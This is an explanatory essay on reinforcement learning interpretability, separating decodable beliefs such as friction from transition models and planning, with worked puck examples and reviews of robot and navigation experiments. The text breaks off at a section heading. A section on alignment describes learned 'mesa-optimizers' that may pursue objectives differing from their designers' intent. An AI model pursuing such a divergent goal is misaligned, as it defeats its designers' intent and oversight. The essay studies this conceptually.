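# From decodable beliefs about the environment to claims of internal world models and planning

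## The four claims: information, use, prediction and planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (usually a neural network) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Some agents include a separate component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. *Model-free* agents are trained without this component, but the term describes only the training, so the network might still learn to make such predictions itself. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have looked for signs that model-free agents learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions.

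Much of the evidence comes from experiments like this hypothetical one. A wheeled robot must cross a room and stop on a mark. Its engineers trained it in simulation on thousands of floors, some like ice and some like rubber, and gave it no friction sensor. Its controller is a *recurrent policy*, a network that chooses each action from the current sensor readings and a memory. The memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that the network updates at every step. After training, a researcher records these numbers on many floors and fits a linear regression to predict the true friction from them. About a second into a drive, a weighted sum of the numbers gives the floor's friction. What does this result tell us about the robot?

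In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built one controller for many quadrotors, small drones with four propellers. They drew 1,000 simulated drones at random, trained a teacher network on each by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single recurrent network to imitate all the teachers. This network has 2,084 parameters and a memory of 16 numbers. Nobody trained it to report a physical quantity, yet a linear regression on its memory predicted a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949, meaning that it accounted for about 95 percent of the variance. The estimate also improved during a flight. They call this "emergent implicit system identification", after the engineers' term for estimating a machine's parameters from its behaviour. RAPTOR stands for "Real-time Adaptive Policy Through Online Reasoning", but a regression cannot show that the controller reasons.

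Friction and thrust-to-weight ratio are *environment parameters*, which stay fixed during an episode and which the agent cannot observe directly. Agents come to store them in memory because of *domain randomization*, which means training an agent across many simulated environments with randomly drawn parameters. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) applied it to a recurrent policy that pushed a puck. The policy succeeded in 89 percent of trials on the real robot, compared with 48 percent for a version trained with constant puck friction. Eschmann and colleagues point out that a policy without memory has to act cautiously enough for every machine it might be controlling. A recurrent policy can adjust to the machine by comparing its recent commands with what happened next.

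Ideally, such a memory would hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over the parameter given everything the agent has observed and done. The term doesn't imply consciousness. The researcher's regression is a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. A linear probe for friction returns one number, so even a perfect one doesn't show whether the memory also holds the uncertainty about friction that a belief would include.

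### From a decoded number to a plan

People draw at least four different conclusions from a successful probe, in rising order of strength:

1. **Information.** The robot's memory carries information about the friction.
2. **Use.** The robot's actions depend on that information.
3. **Prediction.** The network contains a *transition model*, that is, information about what state would follow from each available action, including actions the robot would never take.
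4. **Planning.** The network uses that model, at the moment of choice, to work out where possible actions lead, and acts accordingly.

The probe supports the claim about information. Each of the others needs evidence of its own.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define use through intervention. A system uses a quantity M if forcing M to a different value changes the distribution of the system's outputs. They prove that decoding does not imply use with an example in which a representation consists of M and an unrelated number Z, and the output is the sign of Z. A probe reads M perfectly, but changing M does not affect the output. Testing whether a robot uses its stored friction estimate requires changing the signal in its memory while holding the sensor readings fixed. Swapping the actual floor is not enough, because that changes how the wheels slip, which changes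 the sensor readings and therefore the actions of even a controller with no memory.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a network to store information it does not use. First, when the activations have many dimensions, linear maps are so flexible that one may well pick out an aspect of the world that the output never depends on. Second, the information may already have been in the input. A theorem by Floris Takens guarantees that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of an n-dimensional deterministic system. A memory that kept only a short log of motor commands and wheel speeds could therefore also contain information about the friction, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can read.

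Experiments have also found a gap between decoding and use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) probed the activations of image networks that count objects, and also patched them by copying activations from one run into another. In the final layer, probes read the count with high accuracy from the positions that correspond to the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer although probes recovered little. Elazar and colleagues used *amnesic probing*, which deletes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

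In the drone's case, there is some reason to expect the student to use the thrust-to-weight ratio, since the teachers behave differently on different drones and the student can only imitate them all by telling the drones apart. But it might tell them apart using some other quantity that varies with the ratio.

Suppose the wheeled robot does use its friction estimate. Its network could do so with the equivalent of a lookup table, learned in training, that gives a top speed for each level of friction, with lower speeds for slippery floors. The table doesn't represent where the robot would end up if it drove faster. To predict that, the network would need something equivalent to the formula for stopping distance, d = v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration of gravity. At two metres per second, the robot slides about 0.68 metres if μ is 0.3 and half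 as far if μ is 0.6. A network can represent friction, which is one input to this formula, without implementing the formula. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues, using the example of a drawer that may or may not be latched, that an internal state good enough to rank one policy's actions may be useless for estimating forces or pursuing another objective.

An agent can estimate friction accurately without having a transition model. A decent counterargument is that inferring friction from the robot's motion by Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, the probability of the observed motion under each possible friction. That likelihood is part of the transition function, so an agent with an accurate belief would seem to have a transition model already. But a network need not follow Bayes' rule step by step. It can learn to map commands and the resulting motion directly to a friction estimate, without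 ever being able to predict the motion from the command and the friction. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists state inference and forward dynamics as separate components. I think the counterargument makes a transition model more plausible only where the agent's estimates stay accurate under actions that its training rarely covered.

Even a complete transition model would not make the robot a planner. Chu and colleagues treat the planner as separate from the world model it queries, and they note that a weather emulator can simulate the atmosphere well with no planner attached. An agent might use a transition model only to keep its belief up to date. The network would predict the result of the action it has just taken, compare the prediction with the sensor readings and correct its estimate, without considering any future action.

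### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" to mean either a representation of how things are or a representation of how things would change, which blurs these distinctions.

Li and colleagues mean the former. They illustrate their definition with a diagram of a robot vacuum cleaner. In the top row, a neural network turns a camera image of the living room into internal activations and then into motor commands. The bottom row describes the same events more simply. It reduces the living room to the robot's position on a floor plan, and that position determines how the robot moves. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal activations to the same floor-plan position that simplifying the living room directly would give. In symbols, g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W), where W is the world, α the camera, f₁ the first part of the network,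 g the probe and φ the simplification.

This alone would be too permissive, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple function could not have recovered it from the raw input, and *emergent* only if such a function could not recover it from the output. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output, here the robot's motion, follows from the position on the floor plan. They deliberately do not require the ability to simulate the results of actions, which they leave for future work. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) also omit this requirement in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, where a network learns a world model when it recovers, up to a simple transformation, the hidden variables that generated its data.

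Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, mean something else by the term, and contrast their usage with work on representations of state alone. Their world model is an approximation of the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, with an error no larger than some bound ε for every transition. In an environment where the current state settles the odds of what comes next, such a one-step function is enough to predict how events would unfold under any policy whatever. (Their theorems concern when an agent's competence guarantees that its policy determines such a function.)

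The same finding can meet one definition of a world model and not the other. A probe recovers the vacuum cleaner's position from its network's activations, the same probe fails on the raw camera image and on the motor commands, and changing the stored position changes where the machine goes. By the standard of Li and colleagues, the network has a learned, emergent and causal world model. Richens and colleagues would need a value for every action, and the experiment did not produce these. For example, the position alone is not enough to work out where the machine would be in one second if it turned its left wheel at full speed. The friction probe falls short in the same way, since a single coefficient is not a transition function either.

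An agent could also meet the definition based on its policy without meeting the one based on its activations. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes its environment fully, so the state is part of the input and a copy of it inside the network would not count as learned. The policy might still determine the transition function, which their procedure recovers by giving the agent choices between goals, without probing its activations.

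*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes "implicit" world models, in which predictive structure shapes a policy's behaviour but cannot be queried to simulate a future. A recurrent policy with a decodable friction estimate could easily be given that label, and a reader who knows the term "world model" from reinforcement learning would then infer far more than the probe found. It is safer to call a map or a parameter estimate a *state representation* and to keep *transition model* for the function from actions to outcomes.

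### What counts as planning

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning required an agent to consult an explicit world model, which excludes model-free agents by definition. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition without that requirement. Under this definition, a plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions.

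For the robot approaching its mark, this would mean representing something like "coast for a second, then brake", predicting that this would carry it past the mark on this floor, and therefore braking earlier. The table of friction and top speed does not qualify because it contains no sequence of actions. A network that had memorised one braking routine for each type of floor might represent a sequence but would not evaluate it. A network whose activations forecast its own next few moves without affecting them would fail the condition on influence. A robot that does none of this follows a *reactive policy*. It maps its current state representation, which can be excellent, to an action without computing what candidate actions would bring about.

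Bush and colleagues' definition allows any method of predicting consequences, so a planner may need predictions for only the few actions it considers, not the complete transition function that Richens and colleagues describe.

Algorithms also differ in when they use a model of the environment. Some use it only during training, for instance to generate imagined experience from which a policy learns, and the trained policy may then act without it. Bush and colleagues mean planning at decision time, as in MuZero, a game-playing system that runs a tree search over the predictions of its learned model before it selects a move. The training method does not determine whether an agent plans in this sense. A model-based method can produce a reactive policy, and the agent in which Bush and colleagues report internal plans, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, was trained with a model-free method.

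### Why planning matters for alignment

The claim about planning is particularly relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A network that becomes an optimizer through training is called a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. Its internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on, in which case it could competently pursue the wrong goal in situations that training never covered. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, is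 not one. A decoded friction coefficient involves neither a search nor an objective, so it gives no reason by itself to call a policy a learned optimizer. A policy that does no search can still be unsafe, because a reactive policy can also have learned to head for the wrong thing, and Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary for the danger they describe.

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to suspect search in agents trained across varied environments. In their toy model, training divides a fixed amount P of optimization among N environments that each need a completely different policy. If the network performs x units of search, and producing that ability uses f(x) of the training optimization, each environment receives (P − f(x))/N + x in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and x dominates. Hubinger and colleagues add that memory makes learned search easier.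 Domain randomization also uses many environments, but they don't each need a completely different policy. Floors that differ in friction, for example, need only variations on one way of driving. Similarly, Eschmann and colleagues trained a drone network with 2,084 parameters to imitate all 1,000 teachers, so the teachers' policies must have a great deal in common.

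## How a controller can know the friction without looking ahead

A robot arm has to slide a puck exactly one metre across a table with a single push, because the puck is out of reach afterwards. Friction varies from table to table, so the robot first gives the puck a test push at 1 metre per second, and it stops after 0.255 metres. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives μ = v²/(2gd), so with g at 9.8 m/s² the friction coefficient is 0.20. The robot then puts the puck back and has to choose the correct launch speed, v = √(2μgd), which is 1.98 m/s on this table and would be 2.80 m/s on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4.

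Two different kinds of controller could produce these speeds. A *reactive controller* has learned, from thousands of pushes on different tables, which speed goes with which friction and distance. Given a friction of 0.20 and a distance of one metre, it returns 1.98 m/s without predicting where the puck will go. A *planner* contains a simulator of a sliding puck. It sets the simulator's friction to 0.20, tries a range of launch speeds, and picks the one that brings the simulated puck closest to the target, which is also 1.98 m/s.

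Both controllers keep 0.20 in memory between the test push and the launch, so a probe reads the friction equally well from either. They also behave identically on every table with uniform friction. Overwriting 0.20 with 0.40 doesn't distinguish them either, because both then launch at 2.80 m/s. That intervention would show that a controller uses its friction estimate, but not how.

The reactive controller arguably has a model of the puck, since its mapping is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. If it has learned speeds for many distances, an outsider can run the mapping backwards to predict how far a puck will slide. For a puck launched at 1.5 m/s on this table, the outsider looks for the distance at which the controller would choose that speed, which is 0.57 metres. Richens and colleagues likewise recover a transition function from an agent's choices between goals. But the controller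 itself never predicts where a push would lead, so it isn't planning.

### A surface that changes halfway

The two controllers come apart on a surface that is new to them. Suppose the friction is 0.2 for the first half metre and 0.4 from there on, and an engineer gives both controllers this information before the launch. The planner enters the change in its simulator and tries its candidate speeds again. This is where the puck would stop for three of them:

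| Launch speed | Friction 0.2 throughout | Friction 0.4 throughout | Friction 0.2, then 0.4 after 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.75 m |
| 2.42 m/s | 1.49 m | 0.75 m | 1.00 m |
| 2.80 m/s | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.25 m |

The planner launches the puck at 2.42 m/s and hits the target. The reactive controller has one input for friction, and it still holds the 0.20 from the test push. The engineer's message might reach the network through another input, but if that input never varied in training, the network has not learned to use it. The controller launches the puck at 1.98 m/s, and the puck enters the rougher half at 1.4 m/s and stops at 0.75 metres.

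This test works only because the surface is new to the controller. A reactive controller trained on two-part surfaces, with inputs for both frictions and the position of the boundary, would have learned to launch at 2.42 m/s without simulating anything. Even the original mapping would succeed if the engineer did the physics for it by entering the average friction, because a friction of 0.3 over the whole metre requires the same 2.42 m/s. Failing the test does not rule out planning, because a planner whose simulator allows only one friction value per table would launch at 1.98 m/s, just like the reactive controller.

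It also matters that the robot gets only one push. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) compared two simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one, the arm stays within reach of an object and can keep pushing it towards a target. In the other, it usually has one chance to slide a puck there. Policies trained across a wide range of frictions did remarkably well at pushing, because the arm could correct its errors, but very poorly at sliding. If our robot could push the puck a second time, a reactive controller could correct a first push that fell short, and its success would be little evidence of foresight.

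### Why reward favours remembering the friction

Nobody has to reward a controller for estimating friction. Suppose half the tables have a friction of 0.2 and half 0.4, and the penalty is the square of the distance by which the puck misses. A controller that ignores the test push must use the same speed on all of them. Its best choice is about 2.17 m/s, which sends the puck 20 centimetres too far on the slippery tables and leaves it 40 centimetres short on the rough ones. A controller that remembers the result of the test push can avoid both errors. Training by trial and error therefore favours memories that tell the tables apart. (The memory need not hold the friction coefficient itself. The distance that the puck slid in the test would do just as well.)

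The same reasoning applies whenever the best action depends on something hidden. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, start from the standard result that the most reward an agent can expect after each action depends on its history only through its belief, so an agent with an accurate belief can forget everything else. They trained recurrent networks to estimate this expected reward in several tasks. In one, the agent sees at the start which way a treasure lies and must remember it while walking down a long corridor to a junction. As the networks collected more reward, their memories carried more information about the exact belief.

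Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. The agent received noisy observations of these variables, but its memory held less information about them as training went on. A puck-sliding network should likewise learn to retain information about the friction but not the colour of the table. The networks did learn a kind of prediction, since they estimated the total future reward for each action as a single number. But a network can learn to estimate this number without representing the state each action would lead to.

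### Robots with this structure

Roboticists have deliberately built reactive controllers that estimate friction. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained a policy in simulation by model-free reinforcement learning and gave it the true environment parameters, such as friction or mass, as extra inputs. A robot in an unfamiliar place doesn't have these values, so they trained another network to estimate them from the last few states and actions. They call this *online system identification*. At every step, the policy receives the estimate and returns an action.

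Yu and colleagues present this as a form of precomputation. If someone had worked out the best policy for every possible set of physical parameters in advance, the robot would only need to recognise which set it faced. During training, the simulator supplies the consequences of actions and these shape the policy, so the robot doesn't have to work them out when it acts.

Yu and colleagues trained the estimator by regression on simulated histories. The first version worked badly with the policy because they had trained it only on histories in which the policy acted on the correct parameters. Any small error in the estimate led to unfamiliar movements, which led to further errors. They fixed this by adding histories in which the policy acted on wrong estimates. The estimator had learned which parameters go with which familiar patterns of movement, since one that worked from general laws of motion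 should have handled the unfamiliar movements too.

One of their tests resembles the changed surface in the puck example. A simulated one-legged hopper crossed a track with a friction of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 metres, where the friction was different. Although the friction had never changed during a training run, the estimate followed the change, and the hopper did better than one with its friction input fixed at 0.9. The hopper could do this without looking ahead because it touches the ground repeatedly and can measure the new friction after reaching it, an opportunity the puck doesn't have.

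In another test, Yu and colleagues had the policy swing up and balance poles that were longer and heavier than any in training. The policy did better when given the estimator's output than when given the true parameters. They suggest that the estimator may have learned to switch between behaviours that the policy already had. If so, its output is more like a setting for the policy than a measurement of the world. A planner using an accurate simulator would not benefit from wrong parameter values in this way.

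*Rapid Motor Adaptation*, or *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), extended the idea to a four-legged robot. The method first compresses 17 environmental quantities, including friction, payload and motor strength, into 8 numbers called *extrinsics*. Model-free reinforcement learning trains the compression and the walking policy together, so the extrinsics come to encode whatever helps the robot walk. A separate network then learns to estimate the extrinsics from the last half second of states and actions. On the robot, this network updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy uses the latest estimate to choose joint positions 100 times a second.

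In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials, compared with 52.1 percent when Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation and 76.2 percent when they supplied the true extrinsics. A version that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly succeeded in 56.5 percent. Kumar and colleagues point out that the extrinsics don't have to be physically correct, as long as they lead to the right action. When the real robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the eight numbers shifted as its feet began to slip, and stayed shifted after it regained its gait. It got across in 90 percent of runs. The policy had already experienced similar changes in training, where the simulator redrew the parameters at random moments, on average every 2.5 seconds of walking.

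*Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (Zhou, Pinto and Gupta, 2019) describes the robot most similar to the one with the puck. It was trained to strike an object so that it comes to rest at a target. The object's mass and damping varied. Before each attempt, the robot made a short series of test movements, and a network condensed the results into a few numbers for the striking policy to use. Prediction did play a part in training, since Zhou and colleagues rewarded test movements that helped another network predict what would happen next. But the striking policy received only the condensed numbers, and the robot did not use the predicting network to choose how to strike.

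Agents with a learned transition model can store the same sort of estimate. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) feeds an estimate of friction or mass into a model that predicts how the environment will respond, and trains the policy on sequences of events imagined with that model. Adding the estimate raised the average reward over five tasks by 41 percent compared with DreamerV2, the model-based agent it builds on. So finding a friction estimate in an agent doesn't show whether the agent has a learned transition model.

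### Does updating a belief require a model?

Kumar and colleagues compare their estimator to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. A Kalman filter contains equations of motion, so one could again object that an agent with an accurate belief must already have a transition model.

The mathematics seems to support this. Lambrechts and colleagues write out the exact update for an agent that has belief b, takes action a and observes o′. For discrete states it is

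b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

Here O is the probability of the observation in the new state s′, and T is the transition function. The sum uses T to carry the old belief forward through the action. The factor O then raises the probability of states that fit the observation. When the only hidden quantity is a fixed friction μ and everything else is visible, the update simplifies to

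b′(μ) ∝ P(s′ | s, a, μ) · b(μ).

The robot's belief update now depends only on the transition probability. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to frictions of 0.2 and 0.4, and its distance measurements have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. For the test push, the stopping formula gives 0.255 metres at the lower friction and 0.128 metres at the higher one. The measured 0.255 metres is about 26 times as probable under the lower friction, so the probability the robot assigns to 0.2 rises from 50 to 96 percent. To calculate its belief this way, the robot must be able to predict where the puck will stop for each friction.

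But the robot can reach the same belief without that calculation. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, describe the likelihood as a forward map from parameters to observations. Scientists often have a simulator that can generate observations but no way to compute their probabilities. They can draw parameters at random, simulate observations, and train a network on the pairs. *GenSBI* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In *neural likelihood estimation*, the network learns to go from parameters to data, so it is a predictive model. In *neural posterior estimation*, it learns to go from data to parameters, and returns the belief in one pass. Ramos and colleagues used neural posterior estimation to infer the friction in their puck-sliding task, and treated the simulator as a black box.

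For a test push at 1 m/s, the map from data to parameter is very simple: μ = 0.051/d. A network can learn this curve from examples. It takes a distance that the puck has already travelled and returns a friction. If we want to know where the puck would stop after a launch at 2 m/s, the network has no input for the hypothetical speed and no output for the answer. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

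P(outcome | μ, push) = P(μ | outcome, push) · P(outcome | push) / P(μ).

The estimator supplies only the first factor on the right. To predict an outcome, the agent would also need to know how often each outcome follows each push, and would have to run the estimator on outcomes that haven't happened.

The objection is still partly right when an estimator works for many different actions. If the robot had trained with test pushes at all speeds, its estimator would have to represent the general relationship between speed, distance and friction. An outsider could then extract the stopping distance for any push from the network, just as with the mapping from friction to launch speed. But the network would still lack a procedure for using this information to compare future pushes.

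In some tasks, a belief about the environment amounts to a model of what actions will do. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. An agent can keep an exact belief by counting the wins and losses for each lever, so Bayes' rule reduces to adding one to a counter. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on bandits and found that they earned almost exactly as much as an ideal Bayesian agent. An agent that knows how often each lever pays can already predict the result of pulling it. With friction, the agent still has to put the coefficient through a stopping formula to get a prediction.

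Conversely, networks can develop decodable beliefs without learning the consequences of actions. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on a task taken from experiments with mice. In the task, a drink arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour, except on 10 percent of trials, when no drink comes. Computing exact beliefs about whether a drink is still on its way requires the task's transition probabilities, which the networks did not receive. They learned only to estimate future reward, yet a linear readout of their memory accounted for 67 percent of the variance in the exact beliefs, up from 41 percent before training. The networks did learn to predict reward, but they cannot have learned the consequences of actions, because nothing the animal does in this task affects what happens.

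An agent can learn its beliefs with the help of a transition model and then act without it. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder to turn an agent's history into a belief about its environment, and a decoder to predict states and rewards from that belief. The encoder learned what to represent from the decoder's errors. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the trained agent searched the possible locations systematically and almost optimally, which looks a lot like planning from the outside. But it chose each move using only the encoder and the policy, without the decoder.

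## Experiments that decode physical parameters and maps from memory

Yu et al. and Kumar et al. gave their robots a separate network for estimating the environment. Other researchers trained a single recurrent policy on reward alone and then looked in its memory for the same kind of information. Some also altered the memory to see whether the behaviour changed.

### A robot hand that adapts to its cube

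*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) described a five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate the puzzle. Ordinary software computed the sequence of moves, and a recurrent policy carried them out by rotating the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The policy learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the size and mass of the cube and many other parameters varied over increasingly wide ranges.

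In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times in a row. Its time per flip eventually fell by roughly 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. The cube may simply have started in an awkward position, so the speedup alone doesn't show that the policy had learned anything about it. Akkaya and colleagues therefore erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips, leaving the cube, the hand and the physics unchanged. The next flips took longer before the policy sped up again, so its speed depended partly on something it had stored.

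Akkaya and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the policy's memory but redrawing the physical parameters. The policy again slowed down and recovered, but it failed more often than it had after losing its memory. The researchers suggest that it was still acting on information about the old environment. That is plausible, but the new environments may also have been harder on average, because a hand that has completed ten flips is probably in an easier environment than a random draw would give.

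Akkaya and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the policy's memory whether a parameter was above or below its average, and tested this probe in new environments. At the start of an episode, the probe did little better than guessing. Within seconds it was right more than 80 percent of the time about the size of the Rubik's cube, but only 50 to 60 percent of the time about its mass. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy stores what matters for the task, and that size affects turning a face more than mass does. In support, they note that a policy that tosses a plain block around to reorient it stored more about the block's mass. But size may also be easier to sense. The positions of the fingertips around a cube reveal its size almost directly, while mass can be inferred only from how an object moves, and tossing a block makes the effect of its mass easier to observe.

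A finer probe sorted the cube's size into eight bins. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, started near the 3 bits of a blind guess and levelled off at about 2 bits in less than five seconds, which is like narrowing eight bins to four. Akkaya and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the policy keeps only the information it needs. However, the entropy measures the probe's uncertainty, some of which could remain because the probe is weak. Their comparison of four block policies is more informative. Probes predicted the block's size more accurately for policies trained in more varied environments, with accuracy rising from 68 to 83 percent. One would expect this if variety makes it more useful for a policy to store information about its current environment.

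Akkaya and colleagues describe the policy as updating its belief about the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) during an episode. Their results don't require a belief that general. A policy that had learned one grip for small cubes and another for large ones would also start slowly, speed up, and perform worse after losing its memory. Cube size could also be decoded from its memory.

### Maps in the memory of a blind navigator

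In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house without sight or touch. The agent receives only the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to where it started. At each step it can move 25 centimetres forward, turn by 10 degrees or stop. The researchers used model-free reinforcement learning to train its recurrent network in scans of 483 real buildings, with a reward for approaching and reaching the goal.

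The agent reached the goal on 95.1 percent of trips in 18 buildings it had never been in. It scored 62.9 for path efficiency, where 100 would mean always arriving by the shortest path. A standard algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46, even when an oracle supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

Wijmans and colleagues measured how far back the memory reaches by recomputing it from only the most recent observations. With the current observation alone, the agent almost never reached its destination. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. Because only the memory changed, the improvement shows that the agent uses information from long ago, but it doesn't show what that information is.

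They then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent when the decoder used the memory of an untrained network. Some of what the decoder drew came from patterns it had learned in training rather than from the agent's memory. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew another wall parallel to it, presumably because buildings have corridors.

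The memory is also selective. On most trips, the agent made at least one detour, a loop averaging about 8 metres that returned it near an earlier position. Another decoder, used to reconstruct the agent's earlier positions, made systematic errors on these detours, as if the agent had forgotten them.

In the most striking experiment, one agent (the explorer) reaches the goal, and a second agent (the recipient) then starts the same trip with a copy of the explorer's final memory. The recipient has the same design and is also blind, but it was trained separately to navigate with such memories. Its efficiency was 85.0, about as good as the best agents with cameras. Recipients that began with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points less. So the explorer's memory accounts for about 13 of the 22 points by which the recipient beat the explorer. Some of the rest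 may come from leaving out the trips on which the explorer failed. The recipient did equally well when it had to travel from the goal back to the start.

### Do the shortcuts require planning?

Wijmans and colleagues modelled this experiment on one from 1973, in which Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. When Menzel released it, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the route. The same behaviour in an agent would not by itself show that the agent compares routes on an internal map.

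A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that the explorer's memory has dropped the detours, so it already holds a shorter route that the recipient only has to follow. The return trip rules out a stored list of turns, which would be useless in reverse, but the memory could still hold a list of places to pass through.

Besides cutting out loops, the recipient crossed floor that neither agent had walked on. On trips where the explorer had been inefficient, the recipient's path lay on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point the explorer had visited, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. But these distances are small, the sort that result from cutting across a room instead of following its walls. An agent trained in hundreds of buildings can learn that the space between two points in a room is usually free. It could then walk straight towards a remembered doorway without considering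 any alternative.

The recipient was also trained on a great many transplanted memories, so it could have learned which direction to take for each combination of memory, position and goal. That would be a reactive policy with a map as its input. If the maps are complicated mazes, in which the best first turn depends on a dead end far away, it seems that a policy that picks the right direction on *any* map has to solve a shortest-path problem somewhere in its layers. This argument is much less compelling for ordinary houses, where reaching the goal is mostly a matter of going to the right doorway.

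Wijmans and colleagues also trained recipients without the position sensor. These recipients had only the explorer's memory and their own last action, and they often completed trips of up to 5 metres. To do this, a recipient probably tracks its position by adding up its moves, and so has learned what a step forward does. This knowledge is a small part of a transition model, though the recipient may use it only to track its current position.

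The transplant also gives more evidence about what the memory contains than about how the explorer used it. The recipient is in effect a very capable probe, since it learned to extract whatever in the memory helped it navigate. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they make no claim about how the network stores it.

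### Putting a memory back into the same agent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, transplanted memories without training a new agent to receive them. In their main task, the agent navigates a 10 by 10 maze where about 30 percent of the cells are obstacles, and it sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its memory, so later attempts can benefit from earlier ones. They also studied several video games, three types of recurrent network and two training methods.

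After a few attempts the agent settles on one route, and its memory passes through the same series of values each time. When Li, Wu and colleagues disturbed the memory slightly, it usually returned to this loop, which makes the loop what mathematicians call a *limit cycle*. In untrained networks, small disturbances grew. (In two games with constantly moving enemies or prey, the memory took much longer to settle.)

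An agent that repeats a route receives repeating observations, so some repetition in its memory is unavoidable. To see how much the observations alone explain, Li, Wu and colleagues fed one recorded series of them to a network from 100,000 random starting memories. Only a few clusters of the resulting memory loops produced the right actions, and most of the loops could not have kept the agent on its route.

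Similar routes also produced similar loops. Li, Wu and colleagues measured this with canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the memory values that rise and fall together with weighted sums of the numbers describing the route. They found ten pairs with correlations above 0.7. As a control, they constructed random memories that would produce the same actions, and the correlations for these dropped sharply after the third pair.

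In the transplant experiment, the same policy started a new run with the memory of an agent that had already settled on a good route. It typically needed about 50 steps to settle, compared with about 250 when it started with an empty memory. In repeat transplants, the policy still needed about 50 steps when everything except the memory components that correlated best with the route was randomized. When only those components were randomized, it needed about 250.

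This is better evidence that the agent uses its memory than erasing the whole memory, because it shows which part the behaviour depends on. Li, Wu and colleagues ran the test only in the mazes, with one type of network and one training method. The analysis picked out the important components because they track the agent's route, not the layout of the maze, although Li, Wu and colleagues describe them as encoding a navigation map. A memory that amounted to "right at the first gap, then down to the wall" would save just as much exploration, and an agent can follow such a routine without predicting anything.

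### Walking robots that learn to remember the ground

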